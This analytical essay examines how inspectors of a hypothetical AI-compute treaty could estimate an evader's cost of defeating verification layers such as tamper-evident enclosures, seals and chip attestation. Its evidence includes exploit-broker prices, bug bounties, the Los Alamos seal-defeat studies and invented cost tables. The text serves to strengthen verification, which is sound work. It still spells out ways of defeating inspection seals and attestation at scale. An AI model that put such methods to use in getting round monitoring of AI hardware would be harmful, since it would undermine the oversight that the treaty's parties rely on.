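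The price of one copy of an exploit may be far below the cost of producing it, including failed attempts. If each attempt costs $50,000 and one in four succeeds, the expected cost of a working exploit is $200,000. A developer who can sell it to three customers breaks even at about $67,000 each. Someone who sees only one of those sales and treats its price as the cost of production will underestimate that cost by a factor of three. Toropov charged three times as much for exclusivity, which suggests that he expected to resell his exploits several times.

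In one case, the amount Hacking Team paid for a developer's labour was fairly close to the estimated market price of the exploit he produced. The company believed that firms like Vupen bought most of their exploits and passed on the expense, so it looked for researchers to hire directly. It signed a one-year contract for about $60,000 with Eugene Ching, a developer in Singapore, and paid him a bonus of about $20,000 when he delivered a Windows exploit eight months later. Eight months of the contract plus the bonus comes to about $60,000. Digital News Asia's *Hacking Team leaks* quotes an estimate by *Wired* that the exploit could have sold for $80,000. But Ching had demonstrated an early version before he signed, so the company didn't pay for all of the work.

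A thief can profit from selling an exploit for less than it cost to develop. Operation Zero paid Williams $1.3 million for eight exploits stolen from Trenchant, and he admitted causing losses of more than $35 million, about 27 times as much. That figure is not an estimate of what the exploits cost to build, and it may include future sales that Trenchant could no longer make. But Trenchant probably would not have sold the exploits to a stranger for $1.3 million. Even an honest developer may sell below cost, because the development money is already spent and a patch could soon make the exploit worthless.

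A theft of this kind can also lower the cost to evade, which counts only what the evader spends. If a state can buy a stolen method for $160,000, its cost to evade counts that price rather than the $4 million engineers spent on the method. States also steal exploits themselves. Lawfare's *Using Exploits to Steal Exploits Is as Old as Time* reports that North Korean groups have targeted security researchers to get at flaws before anyone patches them.

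A completed sale, like any successful attack, does set a maximum for what the attack cost. Getting past that iPhone's passcode cost the FBI no more than $900,000. The sale also suggests that the FBI thought its other options were worse, but this is weak evidence of how it judged its own abilities, and it doesn't set a minimum cost for anyone else.

### Comparing products and years

Prices are more useful for comparisons than as absolute figures. When one broker lists two products on the same day, its margin, exaggeration and contract terms probably affect both prices in much the same way, so the ratio between them is less distorted than either price. Differences in demand can still distort the ratio. In January 2019 Zerodium offered up to $500,000 for a Chrome exploit and $100,000 for one against the website software WordPress. Chrome may well be harder to attack, but spies may also have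 more use for a Chrome exploit.

Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* found that exploits for devices at the edge of a network are cheap for the strategic access they provide, and that this helps to explain why state-sponsored spies favour them. If price depended only on usefulness to the buyer, these exploits would be expensive. They are probably cheap because supply is plentiful, which happens when flaws are easy to find. Price can therefore be some evidence of how hard flaws are to find, if the products being compared are about equally useful to buyers.

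iPhones and Android phones come close to meeting this condition. Zerodium offered five times as much for an iPhone chain as for an Android chain in 2015, but by September 2019 it offered 25 percent more for Android. Its iPhone offer had quadrupled in under four years while its Android offer had risen 25-fold. A change that large is reasonable evidence that good Android exploits had become scarcer relative to iPhone exploits. It is not evidence that Android was 25 percent harder to attack in 2019, because Crowdfense offered the same amount for both that year, and by 2024 its highest iPhone offer was above its Android offer.

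Price changes over time can also be informative. *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers* (2022), by Dellago, Simpson and Woods, analysed brokers' price lists. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices*, it found that the published maximums rose by about 44 percent a year, a rate at which offers double in just under two years. Dowd's account of the engineering fits this trend. Taking over an iPhone once required two flaws, one to get in remotely and one to control the core of the operating system. Apple then isolated the browser, which added a third. Later protections required still more flaws and reduced what the attacker gained at the end. If any exploit in the chain fails, the whole chain stops working until the exploit developer replaces that part.

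Prices may also have risen because people were putting more of their lives on their phones, which made every working exploit more valuable to a spy. The lists alone can't separate this effect from greater difficulty, and a single broker's list may not reflect either, as Operation Zero's hundredfold increase shows. A rise that several brokers share over several years, for products whose makers were adding defences at the time, is much better evidence of greater difficulty. Prices for weaker targets give a partial check. Toropov's Flash prices fell slightly between 2013 and 2015, so whatever was pushing up the offers for phones was not raising the price of every exploit.

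### From phones to treaty hardware

Nobody yet buys or sells methods of opening an AI treaty inspector's seal. If a market developed, it might have only one or two buyers, the evader and perhaps the inspectors. Thomas Ptacek, one of the hosts who interviewed Dowd, argued that an exploit is worth nothing unless it fits what an established buyer already does. If he is right, a method of defeating a seal could have a market price of zero whether it took a weekend or ten years to develop.

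If a single evader did want to buy, the price would depend on bargaining and could fall anywhere in a wide range. At the invented site described earlier, the methods for defeating all three layers cost $35 million to develop, and applying them to 10,000 chips costs another $40 million. The alternative, a secret data centre, costs $600 million. If both routes carried the same risk of exposure, the evader could pay up to $560 million for the methods and be no worse off than if it built the data centre. Any price from $35 million to $560 million would be acceptable to both sides, so an analyst who learned the price would know very little about the cost of development.

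A state may not need to buy exploits, and the work it does for itself never produces a price. RAND treated the private group in its study as a stand-in for a state's own hackers, and that group had bought only 4 percent of its flaws from outsiders. Dowd said that China's government has significant capabilities of its own, although it probably also buys from outside. Dowd also suspected that governments hold some techniques that commercial developers don't know about.

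The people best able to defeat a verification layer may also be unwilling to sell the method to outsiders, perhaps because they work for the evading state or are contractors with an exclusive agreement like Trenchant's. If inspectors advertised for a way to open their own seals, they might hear only from less capable teams and conclude that the seals were stronger than they are. Williams's case shows that dishonest managers sometimes break exclusive agreements, but inspectors can't rely on that happening.

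Even a method with a market price would need adapting. A spy agency may use a phone exploit on a few dozen people. The evader at the invented site has to deceive inspectors about each of 10,000 chips for six months, and an exploit that works 95 percent of the time would fail on 500 of them. Each failure might leave a record that inspectors could find. The broker's price covers at most the method's fixed cost and leaves out the labour of applying it to each chip and keeping it hidden.

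Attestation is the layer most likely to get a market price. It depends on firmware and signing keys in commercial chips, and people with no interest in a treaty might want to break those, for example to steal data from a cloud company's customers. Dowd expected demand to grow for flaws in cryptography and hardware, because a weakness in how a device signs its software can bypass many other protections. If several brokers began listing exploits for AI servers, the inspectors could use the prices to compare two manufacturers' chips, or the same chip before and after a redesign, but they would need the same caution that phone prices require.

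Verifiers could not infer an evader's cost from exploit brokers' price lists. Brokers pay most for attacks that work remotely on a machine the attacker has never touched. A state that runs its own data centre can remove chips, probe them with laboratory instruments and destroy as many as it needs to while practising, so its cheapest attack may be one that no broker would list.

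## What does an unclaimed bug bounty prove?

Inspectors who can't find a suitable price on a broker's list could offer a bounty of their own, as Schechter proposed for software. If someone claimed it, that would show that an attack costs at most the amount offered, while a bounty left unclaimed for a long time would suggest that an attack costs at least that much. The minimum would be more valuable for a treaty, because broker sales can't establish one, but the reasoning behind it is much weaker.

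### The ceiling and the floor

Suppose a company offers $100,000 for the first working attack on a rival's product, and someone delivers it. A criminal could have bought the same attack for the same price, so Schechter concludes that the product's cost to break is at most $100,000. It is probably lower, since the seller presumably made a profit.

The company offers a reward for every distinct flaw in its own product, repairs each one and waits until the reports stop. Anyone who expects to find another flaw for less than the reward has a reason to look for it, and to report it to the company rather than sell it to a criminal who bids less. If nobody comes forward, Schechter argues, the company can advertise the reward as the product's minimum cost to break. If that minimum is higher than the upper bound on the rival's cost to break, the company has shown that its product is more secure, at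 least until the rival repairs the flaw.

The ceiling assumes that testers charge for their time, but they may not. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes a contest to extract a secret from the company's RP2350, a small processor with defences against tampering. One winner, Marius Muench, called the work a multi-month project with many dead ends, and said it was fun. The prize was $20,000, but three months' work by a developer who costs $300,000 a year would cost $75,000. An evader who had to hire somebody to do the same work might have paid several times the prize. Once the organisers publish an attack, though, anyone with the right equipment can copy it.

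### A reward that rises

A company that offers $100,000 when most flaws cost $5,000 to find will overpay for nearly all of them. Schechter therefore proposed starting with a small reward and raising it until somebody claims it.

Suppose three testers could find a flaw at costs of $20,000, $26,000 and $60,000. The cheapest tester makes a profit once the reward passes $20,000 and would like to wait for more, but at $26,000 the second tester can claim it first. The payment should therefore fall between $20,000 and $26,000. Without the second tester, it could reach $60,000. The more testers there are with similar skills, the closer the payment comes to the lowest cost.

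*Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) recasts the scheme as an auction in which the price rises until a seller accepts it, then resets for the next flaw. In an invented example, the reward starts at $250 and rises by a dollar an hour. After 32 days without a report, it reaches $1,018, and the company announces this to the trade press.

Real testers don't know in advance what a flaw will cost them to find. As Ozment points out, they pay for the search whether or not they find anything, and only the first to report a flaw gets the reward. Let R be the reward, c the cost of one search, s the chance that it succeeds, and w the finder's chance of being first. A tester who cares only about average profit will search if s·w·R is greater than c. The expected cost of searching until one attempt succeeds is c/s. If no tester thinks the search worthwhile, that implies only that c/s is at least w·R. For example,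 if the finder has a one-in-four chance of being first, an unclaimed reward of $100,000 implies only that the expected cost is at least $25,000. An evader can use a flaw without being the first to find it. Competition between testers therefore makes the rewards paid a better measure of cost, but it makes an unclaimed reward weaker evidence that flaws are expensive to find.

### What the floor takes for granted

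The floor also holds only if enough skilled people know about the offer, can get the product, have legal permission to attack it, trust the payer and have no better buyer for what they find.

An early example came close to meeting these conditions. By 2002 the security company RSA was offering up to $200,000 for breaking keys of the kind its cipher used, and Schechter thought this put a "reassuring lower bound" on the cost of breaking the cipher. The prizes were for factoring large numbers, so entrants needed no special device, and anyone could check a solution by multiplication. But the prizes tested only the mathematics, and a thief could instead copy a key from a badly protected computer. An intelligence agency that could factor the numbers would also have been foolish to reveal that ability for $200,000.

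The supply of skilled people is hard to judge from outside. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied Google's July 2024 increase in the highest reward in one programme, from $31,337 to $101,010. Over the next six months, researchers reported about three more flaws a month in the most sensitive products, and reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. There was no similar increase in Google programmes with unchanged rewards. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a few were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that some may have switched from other companies' programmes.

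Schechter's theory can explain much of this, since a larger reward should bring in flaws that cost more to find. But if a few very good researchers go wherever the pay is best, a reward may go unclaimed because they are busy elsewhere. A state that employs such people can assign them to the target it cares about. Google's programme also received reports of 957 distinct flaws in two years, or about 40 a month, so it never had the period without reports that Schechter's floor requires. A sealed enclosure with a fixed design may suit the method better than software that keeps changing.

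Researchers had little trouble getting Raspberry Pi's chip, which the company sells cheaply and had supplied for the badges at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Yet nobody claimed the original $10,000 prize in the month allowed. The company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of 2024, and four entrants then succeeded. The extra money may have helped, but Muench's account suggests that one month was too short for the work. Raspberry Pi later lowered its estimates of how well the chip detected attempts to disturb its power supply and how much a laser attack costs.

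A second contest began in July 2025, with $20,000 for recovering an encryption key by measuring the chip's power consumption. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reports that nobody had won after almost six months. The company responded by switching off one of the chip's defences and moving the deadline to 31 October 2026. This was sensible, because if nobody can break the weakened version, the full version is presumably at least as strong. Still, the prize covers only one kind of attack, while an evader can use whichever kind is cheapest. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes a security laboratory extracting a secret from a revised version of the chip with lasers and about $250,000 of equipment.

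The law can also keep a capable tester silent. A bounty normally gives researchers the manufacturer's permission, but their own government may object. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) describes a 2021 Chinese rule that requires flaws to be reported to the industry ministry within 48 hours and prohibits disclosing them to foreigners. Since then, Chinese researchers have been publicly credited with reporting fewer flaws.

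Testers may also doubt that they will be paid fairly. Ozment lists several ways for a company to cheat, such as rejecting a report as a duplicate, or planting a flaw and having an accomplice report it to bring down a reward that has climbed too high. Apple (2025) addressed part of this problem by building "Target Flags" into its operating systems. Capturing a flag proves how far an attack got, and Apple can pay the researcher before releasing a fix.

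Apple's programme also faces rival buyers. The company has paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers since 2020, and in October 2025 it said it would double its top reward from $1 million to $2 million, or more than $5 million with bonuses. The broker Crowdfense was advertising $5 million to $7 million while Apple's maximum was still $1 million. Apple says spyware makers' exploit chains cost millions of dollars to develop, and it has seen such chains in use. An unclaimed $1 million reward would therefore have been no evidence that working chains didn't exist.

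Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that blocks malicious software, has been in Apple's bounty programme since 2020, and nobody has reported a complete bypass that works without any action by the user. Apple offered $100,000 for such a bypass to encourage more research, rather than treating the lack of reports as proof of a minimum cost to evade Gatekeeper.

### Bounties in 2026

AI-written reports disrupted many programmes in 2026. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports that curl, a widely used data transfer tool, suspended its paid bounty in January. In March, submissions to the platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled in three weeks, and most were false or of low quality. Google raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million but cut its standard Chrome rewards, because AI tools had made it easy to produce detailed reports of little value (ThaiCERT, 2026, *Google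 Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*). In June Apple began to limit how many reports a researcher could have open at once, and researchers who reach the limit reportedly wait 30 days before filing again (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*). On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source programme, blaming automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

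All of this makes an unclaimed bounty harder to interpret. Nobody can claim a reward that Google has withdrawn, a researcher at Apple's limit may have a real flaw left to report, and a valid report can wait unread among thousands of false ones. AI tools also lower the cost of finding real flaws, so a floor from an earlier year may no longer hold. Schechter had proposed charging testers the cost of handling each report, which would discourage bulk submissions. A contest that requires entrants to hand in a physical object does this without a fee.

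### A bounty on a sealed enclosure

The enclosures at the invented site would suit such a contest, and governments could pay for it. Panton, a US Air Force major, recommended in *Strengthening DoD Cyber Security with the Vulnerability Market* (2013) that the Defense Department use Schechter's method on new systems before deploying them. Under a treaty, neither party would trust a prize that the other controlled, so both could pay into an account at a neutral laboratory that would also judge the claims.

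The parties could set a budget in advance. In Ozment's formula, the total cost of a rising reward is about v·R₀ + r·t, where R₀ is the starting reward, v is the number of flaws testers report, r is the rate of increase and t is the length of the contest. If the reward starts at $100,000 and rises by $50,000 a month for three years, and testers report six flaws, the total is at most $2.4 million. If nobody reports a flaw, the reward ends at $1.9 million.

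The laboratory should pick the samples at random from the production line, so that the manufacturer can't supply specially strengthened ones, and each team should get enough of them to ruin some while practising. Dummy circuit boards can replace the $30,000 chips. Handing out samples reveals little to the inspected state, which already has thousands of enclosures in its own data centre. Some tests should take place in a working server room because, as Ozment notes, new flaws often appear when customers start using a product in settings its testers had not anticipated.

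The rules also have to define what counts as a successful attack. For its first contest, Raspberry Pi (2024) required entrants to make the chip run unauthorised software and use it to read a secret from the chip's memory. The laboratory could similarly put a random code inside each enclosure. A team would receive twenty enclosures, open ten, reseal them and return all twenty, along with the codes from the ten it had opened. It would win if inspectors who didn't know which ten those were found no trace of tampering.

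A team could win this test with a method that would be useless for a violation on 10,000 chips, because a method with a 5 percent chance of leaving a trace each time would leave none in ten openings about 60 percent of the time. If the laboratory demanded hundreds of perfect openings instead, few teams could afford to enter, and an unclaimed prize would be weak evidence. The laboratory could offer a small reward for the ten-enclosure test and a much larger one for a method that works at scale. It should also ask winners to record their hours, equipment and ruined samples, because those records would be better evidence of cost than the size of the prize.

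Flaws are harder to keep secret in a seal than in software. Apple pays only researchers who keep a flaw secret until it has released a fix, and it resolves most reports within 90 days. A seal can't be fixed with a software update. Even for its chip, Raspberry Pi had no remedy for two of the four winning attacks and expected to need a new version of the hardware. Inspectors might take months to replace thousands of enclosures. The inspected state must not learn the method during that time, even though it is paying for part of the contest. As a compromise, the laboratory could tell both governments that a flaw exists and how serious it is, but give the details only to the seal's designers.

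A tester might also sell the method after claiming the reward. Ozment suggests withholding part of the payment if attackers use the flaw before the company has fixed it. That would be a poor deterrent here, because inspectors couldn't tell when someone had used a method that leaves no trace.

Citizens of both treaty parties should be free to enter, since barring those of either country would exclude many of the relevant specialists. If China is a party, it would have to exempt entrants from its 2021 rule. Otherwise they could not legally report to a foreign laboratory, and the Chinese government might learn of a method unknown to the inspectors.

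### Why a state would stay silent

Government laboratories could also enter. If both parties use the same model of enclosure, a government that reports a way to open it would prompt repairs at its rival's sites and its own. A government that intends to comply, and fears that its rival will find the same method, has a reason to report it. A government that is cheating, or wants to be able to cheat later, will say nothing. So although a claim by a state laboratory would prove that the seal had a flaw, the absence of a claim would not show that the state had failed to find one.

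A larger prize would do little to change this. At the invented site, the final reward is $1.9 million, while the alternative to defeating the layers is a secret data centre costing $600 million. Ozment acknowledged in 2004 that a company will not hear about a flaw if its finder values using it more than the reward.

An unclaimed bounty is evidence that outsiders can't open the seal. It is also weak evidence that the state can't, because a seal that is easy for one to open is probably easy for the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a seal is equally likely to be easy or hard to open. If it is easy, outsiders have an 80 percent chance of claiming the bounty within a year, and the state has a 95 percent chance of having a working method. If it is hard, the chances are 5 and 40 percent. Before the bounty is offered, the probability that the state can open the seal is 67.5 percent. After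 a year without a claim, it falls to about 50 percent. More years without a claim can't lower it below 40 percent, the state's chance against a hard seal.

Outsiders may eventually find the method that the state is hiding. Ellis cites studies in which the chance that somebody else rediscovers a software flaw is about 6 to 22 percent a year. At those rates, the chance of rediscovery within five years is between 26 and 71 percent. The chance would probably be lower for a treaty seal, because far fewer people would study it than a popular browser or phone.

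Inspectors can learn more by hiring a team as well as offering a bounty. An unclaimed bounty doesn't show whether a hundred experts failed or none tried, but if a hired team fails, the inspectors at least know who tried, for how long and with what equipment. Schneier, in *Bug Bounties Are Not Security*, calls rewards a reasonable addition to a security programme but no substitute for paid analysts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced* (2025), Raspberry Pi hired the security firm Hextree to attack the chip during the first contest, to make sure of some useful results. Hextree found a weakness of its own in the chip.

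## How is the effort of defeating an untested layer estimated?

Hiring a team to attack a product, as Raspberry Pi did, requires a finished product, and several of the proposed AI verification layers are still designs or early prototypes. Without a market price, a bounty or a team's invoice, an analyst has to estimate the cost of evasion from the work it would take.

### Building an estimate from tasks

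The analyst lists the evasion paths, breaks each one into tasks, and prices the labour, equipment and samples that each task needs. The analyst then adds the cost of failed attempts and should state the total for each path as a range. The cheapest path that keeps the risk of detection low enough determines the layer's rating.

Evaluators of smartcards, the chip cards used for payment and identification, already do most of what this estimate requires. They follow the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which rates an attack by elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it, equipment, and any use of samples with known secrets. They score finding the attack and carrying it out separately, then add the two scores. On the scale that GlobalPlatform (2026) reproduces, a total of 16 to 20 means the card resists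 only attackers with "basic" potential, and 31 or more means it resists those with "high" potential. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) extends this kind of rating to equipment inside protective boxes, which is closer to a treaty enclosure.

Like Sandia's difficulty scores, points can't be compared with a budget. But the scoring separates finding an attack from carrying it out, which a treaty analyst needs because finding it is mostly a fixed cost and carrying it out is a per-unit cost. Smartcard evaluators count the per-unit cost once, while a treaty analyst would have to multiply it by thousands of chips.

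At the invented site, defeating the sealed enclosures cost $10 million plus $3,000 per chip. The following estimate, also invented, could produce those figures.

| Task | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a method | Six engineers for a year at $300,000 each | $1.8M per attempt |
| Practice enclosures | 100 at $2,000 each | $0.2M per attempt |
| Laboratory | Bought once and shared by all attempts | $2M |
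| Opening and restoring | 16 hours of skilled work at $150 an hour, plus $600 of materials | $3,000 per chip |

If one attempt in four produces a working method, the evader needs four attempts on average. Those attempts cost $8 million, and the laboratory brings the fixed cost to $10 million.

That average assumes the evader can keep trying indefinitely. At the invented site, the evader has two years, and the training run takes six months of that. If opening the enclosures takes another six months, only one year is left for development, so the attempts have to run in parallel. The chance that every team fails is 32 percent with four teams and 10 percent with eight, but using eight raises the fixed cost to $18 million. Opening the enclosures takes 160,000 hours of work, so finishing in six months would require about 160 technicians, any of whom might reveal the evasion.

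The weakest entry is the one-in-four chance of success, which is a guess that nobody has checked by measurement. If the chance is one in two, the fixed cost without a deadline is $6 million, and if it is one in twenty, the cost is $42 million. Adding the $30 million for opening the enclosures gives a range of $36 million to $72 million for the whole layer, and the spread comes entirely from uncertainty about the chance of success.

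McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, followed a similar procedure for part of an industrial control system. They listed the known flaws in each component, estimated how long an attacker would need to compromise it, and looked for the easiest path to the target. They then did the same for a version with better security. The improvements had removed 86 percent of the known flaws, but only 42 percent of those in the component on the easiest path. The time needed to compromise that component rose by 13 to 30 percent, depending on the attacker's skill. Judging the system by its total number of flaws would have greatly overstated the improvement.

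Their model also covers a component with no known flaws, which is the closest case to an untested layer. The expected time in days is

t = (1/f − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8

where f is the fraction of flaws that the attacker is skilled enough to exploit, 30.42 is the average number of days between new flaws, and 5.8 is the average delay between the announcement of a flaw and the release of code that exploits it. An expert can exploit every flaw, so f is 1 and t is about 21 days. For a novice, f is 0.15 and t is about 193 days. Both averages come from public records of flaws in ordinary software. A treaty enclosure has no such record, and an analyst who borrowed these numbers for one would be guessing. McQueen and colleagues acknowledge that they had not validated some of their assumptions even for the system they studied.

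### Measuring effort

Rating a protection by the work needed to defeat it predates computers. Testing laboratories rate safes by the tools an attacker may use and the minutes of work the safe withstands, and insurers use these ratings to decide what to cover.

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed something similar for computers. Engineers describe a product's reliability by how long it runs before it fails. Time is a poor measure of security, because a computer that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with the attacker's effort, which includes money, hours, experience, ability and anything learned by practising on a different system. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security function is

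R(e) = P(E > e)

or the chance that the system withstands an attack on which the adversary spends e.

Schechter's cost to break is the average of E, so it can be high even when an attacker has a substantial chance of succeeding cheaply. If E follows an exponential distribution, the usual model for random failures, with a mean of $10 million, an attacker who spends only $1 million succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 percent. A government that treated the $10 million as a minimum would be making a serious mistake. The full curve R(e) would show the risk at lower levels of spending.

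Effort can also describe attacks that have no meaningful duration. Littlewood and colleagues give the examples of a bribe, whose chance of success depends on its size, and a flaw planted before the system goes into use. A treaty evader could bribe an inspector or tamper with chips at the factory.

They were cautious about how widely the idea could be applied. Attempts to demonstrate extremely high reliability in software had been notably unsuccessful, so they advised starting with systems that need only modest security and would suffer enough breaches to study. A verification layer meant to withstand a state needs very high security.

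### Students as attackers

Several of the same researchers then ran a pilot experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden to collect data (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993, *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*). They invited final-year students with a strong interest in computers to attack a network of 22 workstations and a file server while other people were using it. The students had ordinary accounts on the network. They had to report their effort and each breach as they worked, while the system logged their commands.

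Thirteen students took part over seven weeks and filed 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days. About two thirds of the methods were standard ones that the students seem to have already known. Their interest had faded after about five weeks, so the organisers announced a closing date to revive it. A state with a reason to cheat would presumably be more persistent.

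The researchers warned that their totals meant little. Some students reported two successive steps as one breach, while others reported them as two. Some announced an attack but never said how much work it took or whether it succeeded. Estimating effort per breach requires both the number of breaches and the effort spent, so even this small, closely watched experiment could not produce a reliable estimate.

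Later experiments produced clearer results. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses data from intrusion experiments to divide an attacker's work into three phases. In the learning phase, the attacker is getting to know the system and rarely succeeds. *Security intrusion process* (1997), a companion paper based on students' attacks on a distributed computer system, attributes any breach at this stage mainly to luck. In the standard attack phase, the attacker applies known methods and succeeds much more often. When those run out, the attacker enters the innovative phase and has to invent new methods, and breaches become rare again.

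The working times between breaches in the standard phase fitted an exponential distribution. McQueen and colleagues report that the average in Jonsson's experiments was about four hours for a team of two non-professionals, though they could not tell whether this meant four hours in total or four for each person. With an exponential distribution, the expected time to the next breach does not depend on the time already spent, so a team that has worked for ten hours since its last breach can still expect to need another four.

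These results show that researchers can measure effort, at least when students attack an ordinary network with known methods. They are much less useful for an untested layer, which may have no known methods of attack. Its first attackers would spend most of their time in the learning and innovative phases, where the experiments recorded few successes. The four-hour average does not indicate how long the innovative phase would last for experts attacking a tamper-evident enclosure.

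### The Los Alamos seal studies

The closest evidence for enclosures comes from a team led by Roger Johnston at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which attacked security seals for many years. The team counted a seal as defeated when a person could open it and then close or replace it without the inspector noticing. In an early study, *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia examined 94 kinds of seal and learned how to defeat all of them. The laboratory announced defeat times ranging from three seconds to two hours, with an average of four minutes.

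By 2006 the team had studied 244 seals in detail and developed 393 attacks on them. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports results for the fastest attack on each seal by one well-practised person using low-tech methods.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
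| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The seals ranged from simple mechanical to electronic, and some had nuclear uses. None required a high-tech attack. A seal's price was almost no guide to its strength, because each extra dollar added only 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat it.

If the seals at the invented site were no better than the median one, one person could defeat 10,000 of them in about 120 hours with $900 of materials. The invented estimate for the same number of chips was 160,000 hours and $6 million of materials. A purpose-built enclosure with trained inspectors should be harder to defeat than a commercial seal, but the gap between the two estimates is too large to assume, without a test, that each unit would take much effort to defeat.

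The Los Alamos evidence is weaker than the small numbers make it look. Only 7 percent of the attacks fooled seal users or inspectors in a rigorous blind test, and another 7 percent did so in an informal one. For 22 percent, the team demonstrated the attack and the users agreed it would work. For 30 percent, a briefing was enough to convince them, and for the other 34 percent the team relied on its own judgement. So for 86 percent of the attacks, nobody tested whether an inspector would miss the tampering, which is what the cost to evade depends on. The team also found simple, inexpensive countermeasures for 60 percent of the attacks, often a change in how people installed or inspected the seal.

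Tests can also make inspectors look better than they are. Johnston and Garcia, in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, observed that managers often send their best inspectors, who know they are taking part in a test and look harder than usual. Some attacks may be impossible for any inspector to detect. The team could not identify any technology that would reveal about 15 percent of the 289 attacks it had demonstrated by then.

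### Errors in the estimates

Any list of evasion paths may be incomplete, and a missing path can only make the estimate too high. Littlewood and colleagues write that the attacker's role is sometimes to invent what nobody has considered. Johnston and Garcia found no clear point at which to stop looking for attacks, because a team cannot know whether it has found the best one and rarely has the time or money to study all of the hundreds that might work.

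Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many evasion paths they have both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the number of animals that appear in both of two samples, and the same arithmetic works for evasion paths. If one team lists 12 paths, the other lists 10, and 4 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4, or 30. The teams have found 18 between them, so about 12 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious paths and overlook the same obscure ones.

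The estimator's interests can also bias the estimate. Johnston (2006) found in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* that manufacturers, vendors and users typically overestimate, often greatly, how hard their seals are to defeat. For a new AI layer, the designers may be almost the only people who know it well enough to estimate the effort of defeating it, so a treaty body should have outsiders make a separate estimate.

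Published attacks can make an estimate too low, because their headline figures often cover equipment and leave out labour. Suppose three researchers work for nine months and defeat a device with $1,000 of parts. At $300,000 a year each, their time costs $675,000, which is several hundred times the price of the parts. The same caution applies to reports of attacks on AI chips' attestation. The Los Alamos figures omit practice time, although the team says that becoming proficient often took much longer than devising the attack. The median of 12 minutes also comes from people with up to 15 years of experience with seals, and beginners might need far longer to find the same weakness.

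For this reason, Johnston and Garcia recommend that anyone reporting an attack state the time and cost of devising, developing and practising it separately from the time and cost of carrying it out. They also recommend reporting the assessors' qualifications and conflicts of interest, any inside information they used, and how many of their attacks they had only partly demonstrated. An analyst could put such figures directly into a bottom-up estimate.

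Someone who opens thousands of identical enclosures will get faster with practice, so the first few attempts in a laboratory are a poor guide to the per-unit cost. If practice cut the work per chip at the invented site from 16 hours to 4, labour for the 10,000 chips would fall from $24 million to $6 million. The evader would need about 40 technicians instead of 160, which would make the secret easier to keep. The cost of the practice should be counted as part of the fixed cost.

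Counting only parts may understate the cost of a known attack by a factor of several hundred, and missing a cheap path may overstate the cost of evasion by just as much. An analyst doesn't know how large either error is, and so can't assume that they will cancel out.

### One method, thousands of chips

A method that works on one enclosure will usually work on others of the same design. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief*, worked out in 2003 what this means for software that many organisations use. They first consider a thief who robs one victim after another with the same exploit. Let ℓ be the loot from each theft, s the chance that a theft succeeds, c the chance of conviction, F the cost of punishment, and d the chance that a use of the exploit reveals it, after which everyone repairs the flaw. The exploit is worth

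(s·ℓ − c·F) / d

to the thief. If each victim holds $10,000, every theft succeeds, nobody convicts the thief and d is 2 percent, the exploit is worth $500,000. Finding it for $100,000 is then profitable, although no victim has more than a tenth of that to lose. An organisation that compared the cost of an attack only with its own assets would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

Schechter and Smith allow the simpler comparison for insiders, who typically commit a single crime against a single target. A state cheating at its own data centre differs from these insiders because it can spread the fixed cost over 10,000 identical chips and use the same method at its other sites.

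The formula assumes that a thief keeps the earlier loot after the exploit is discovered. But a treaty evader who is caught loses everything, because a single suspicious enclosure can expose the whole violation. This resembles Schechter and Smith's second case, in which a thief attacks many targets at once and loses all the loot if detected at any of them. Each additional target adds both loot and risk. If every target adds the same risk r, the chance of getting away with n of them is 1 − n·r. With r at 0.01 percent, a thief who wants the largest average profit attacks about 5,000 targets and accepts a 50 percent chance of losing everything. A treaty evader who wants to keep the risk at 5 percent could use only 500 chips, a twentieth of what the training run needs.

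On these assumptions, having thousands of chips would protect the inspectors well. But Schechter and Smith argue that each further target adds extremely little risk for the evader when all the targets have the same defence. If the inspectors' procedure can't detect the method at the first enclosure, it probably can't at the ten-thousandth. Their remedy is to vary the defences. Inspectors could use four enclosure designs, each protecting 2,500 chips, so that the evader has to develop four methods. If each method cost $10 million to develop, the evader's fixed cost would rise to $40 million. The inspectors would have to pay for and test four designs, and it would be more likely that at least one was weak, but a weakness in one design would expose only a quarter of the chips.

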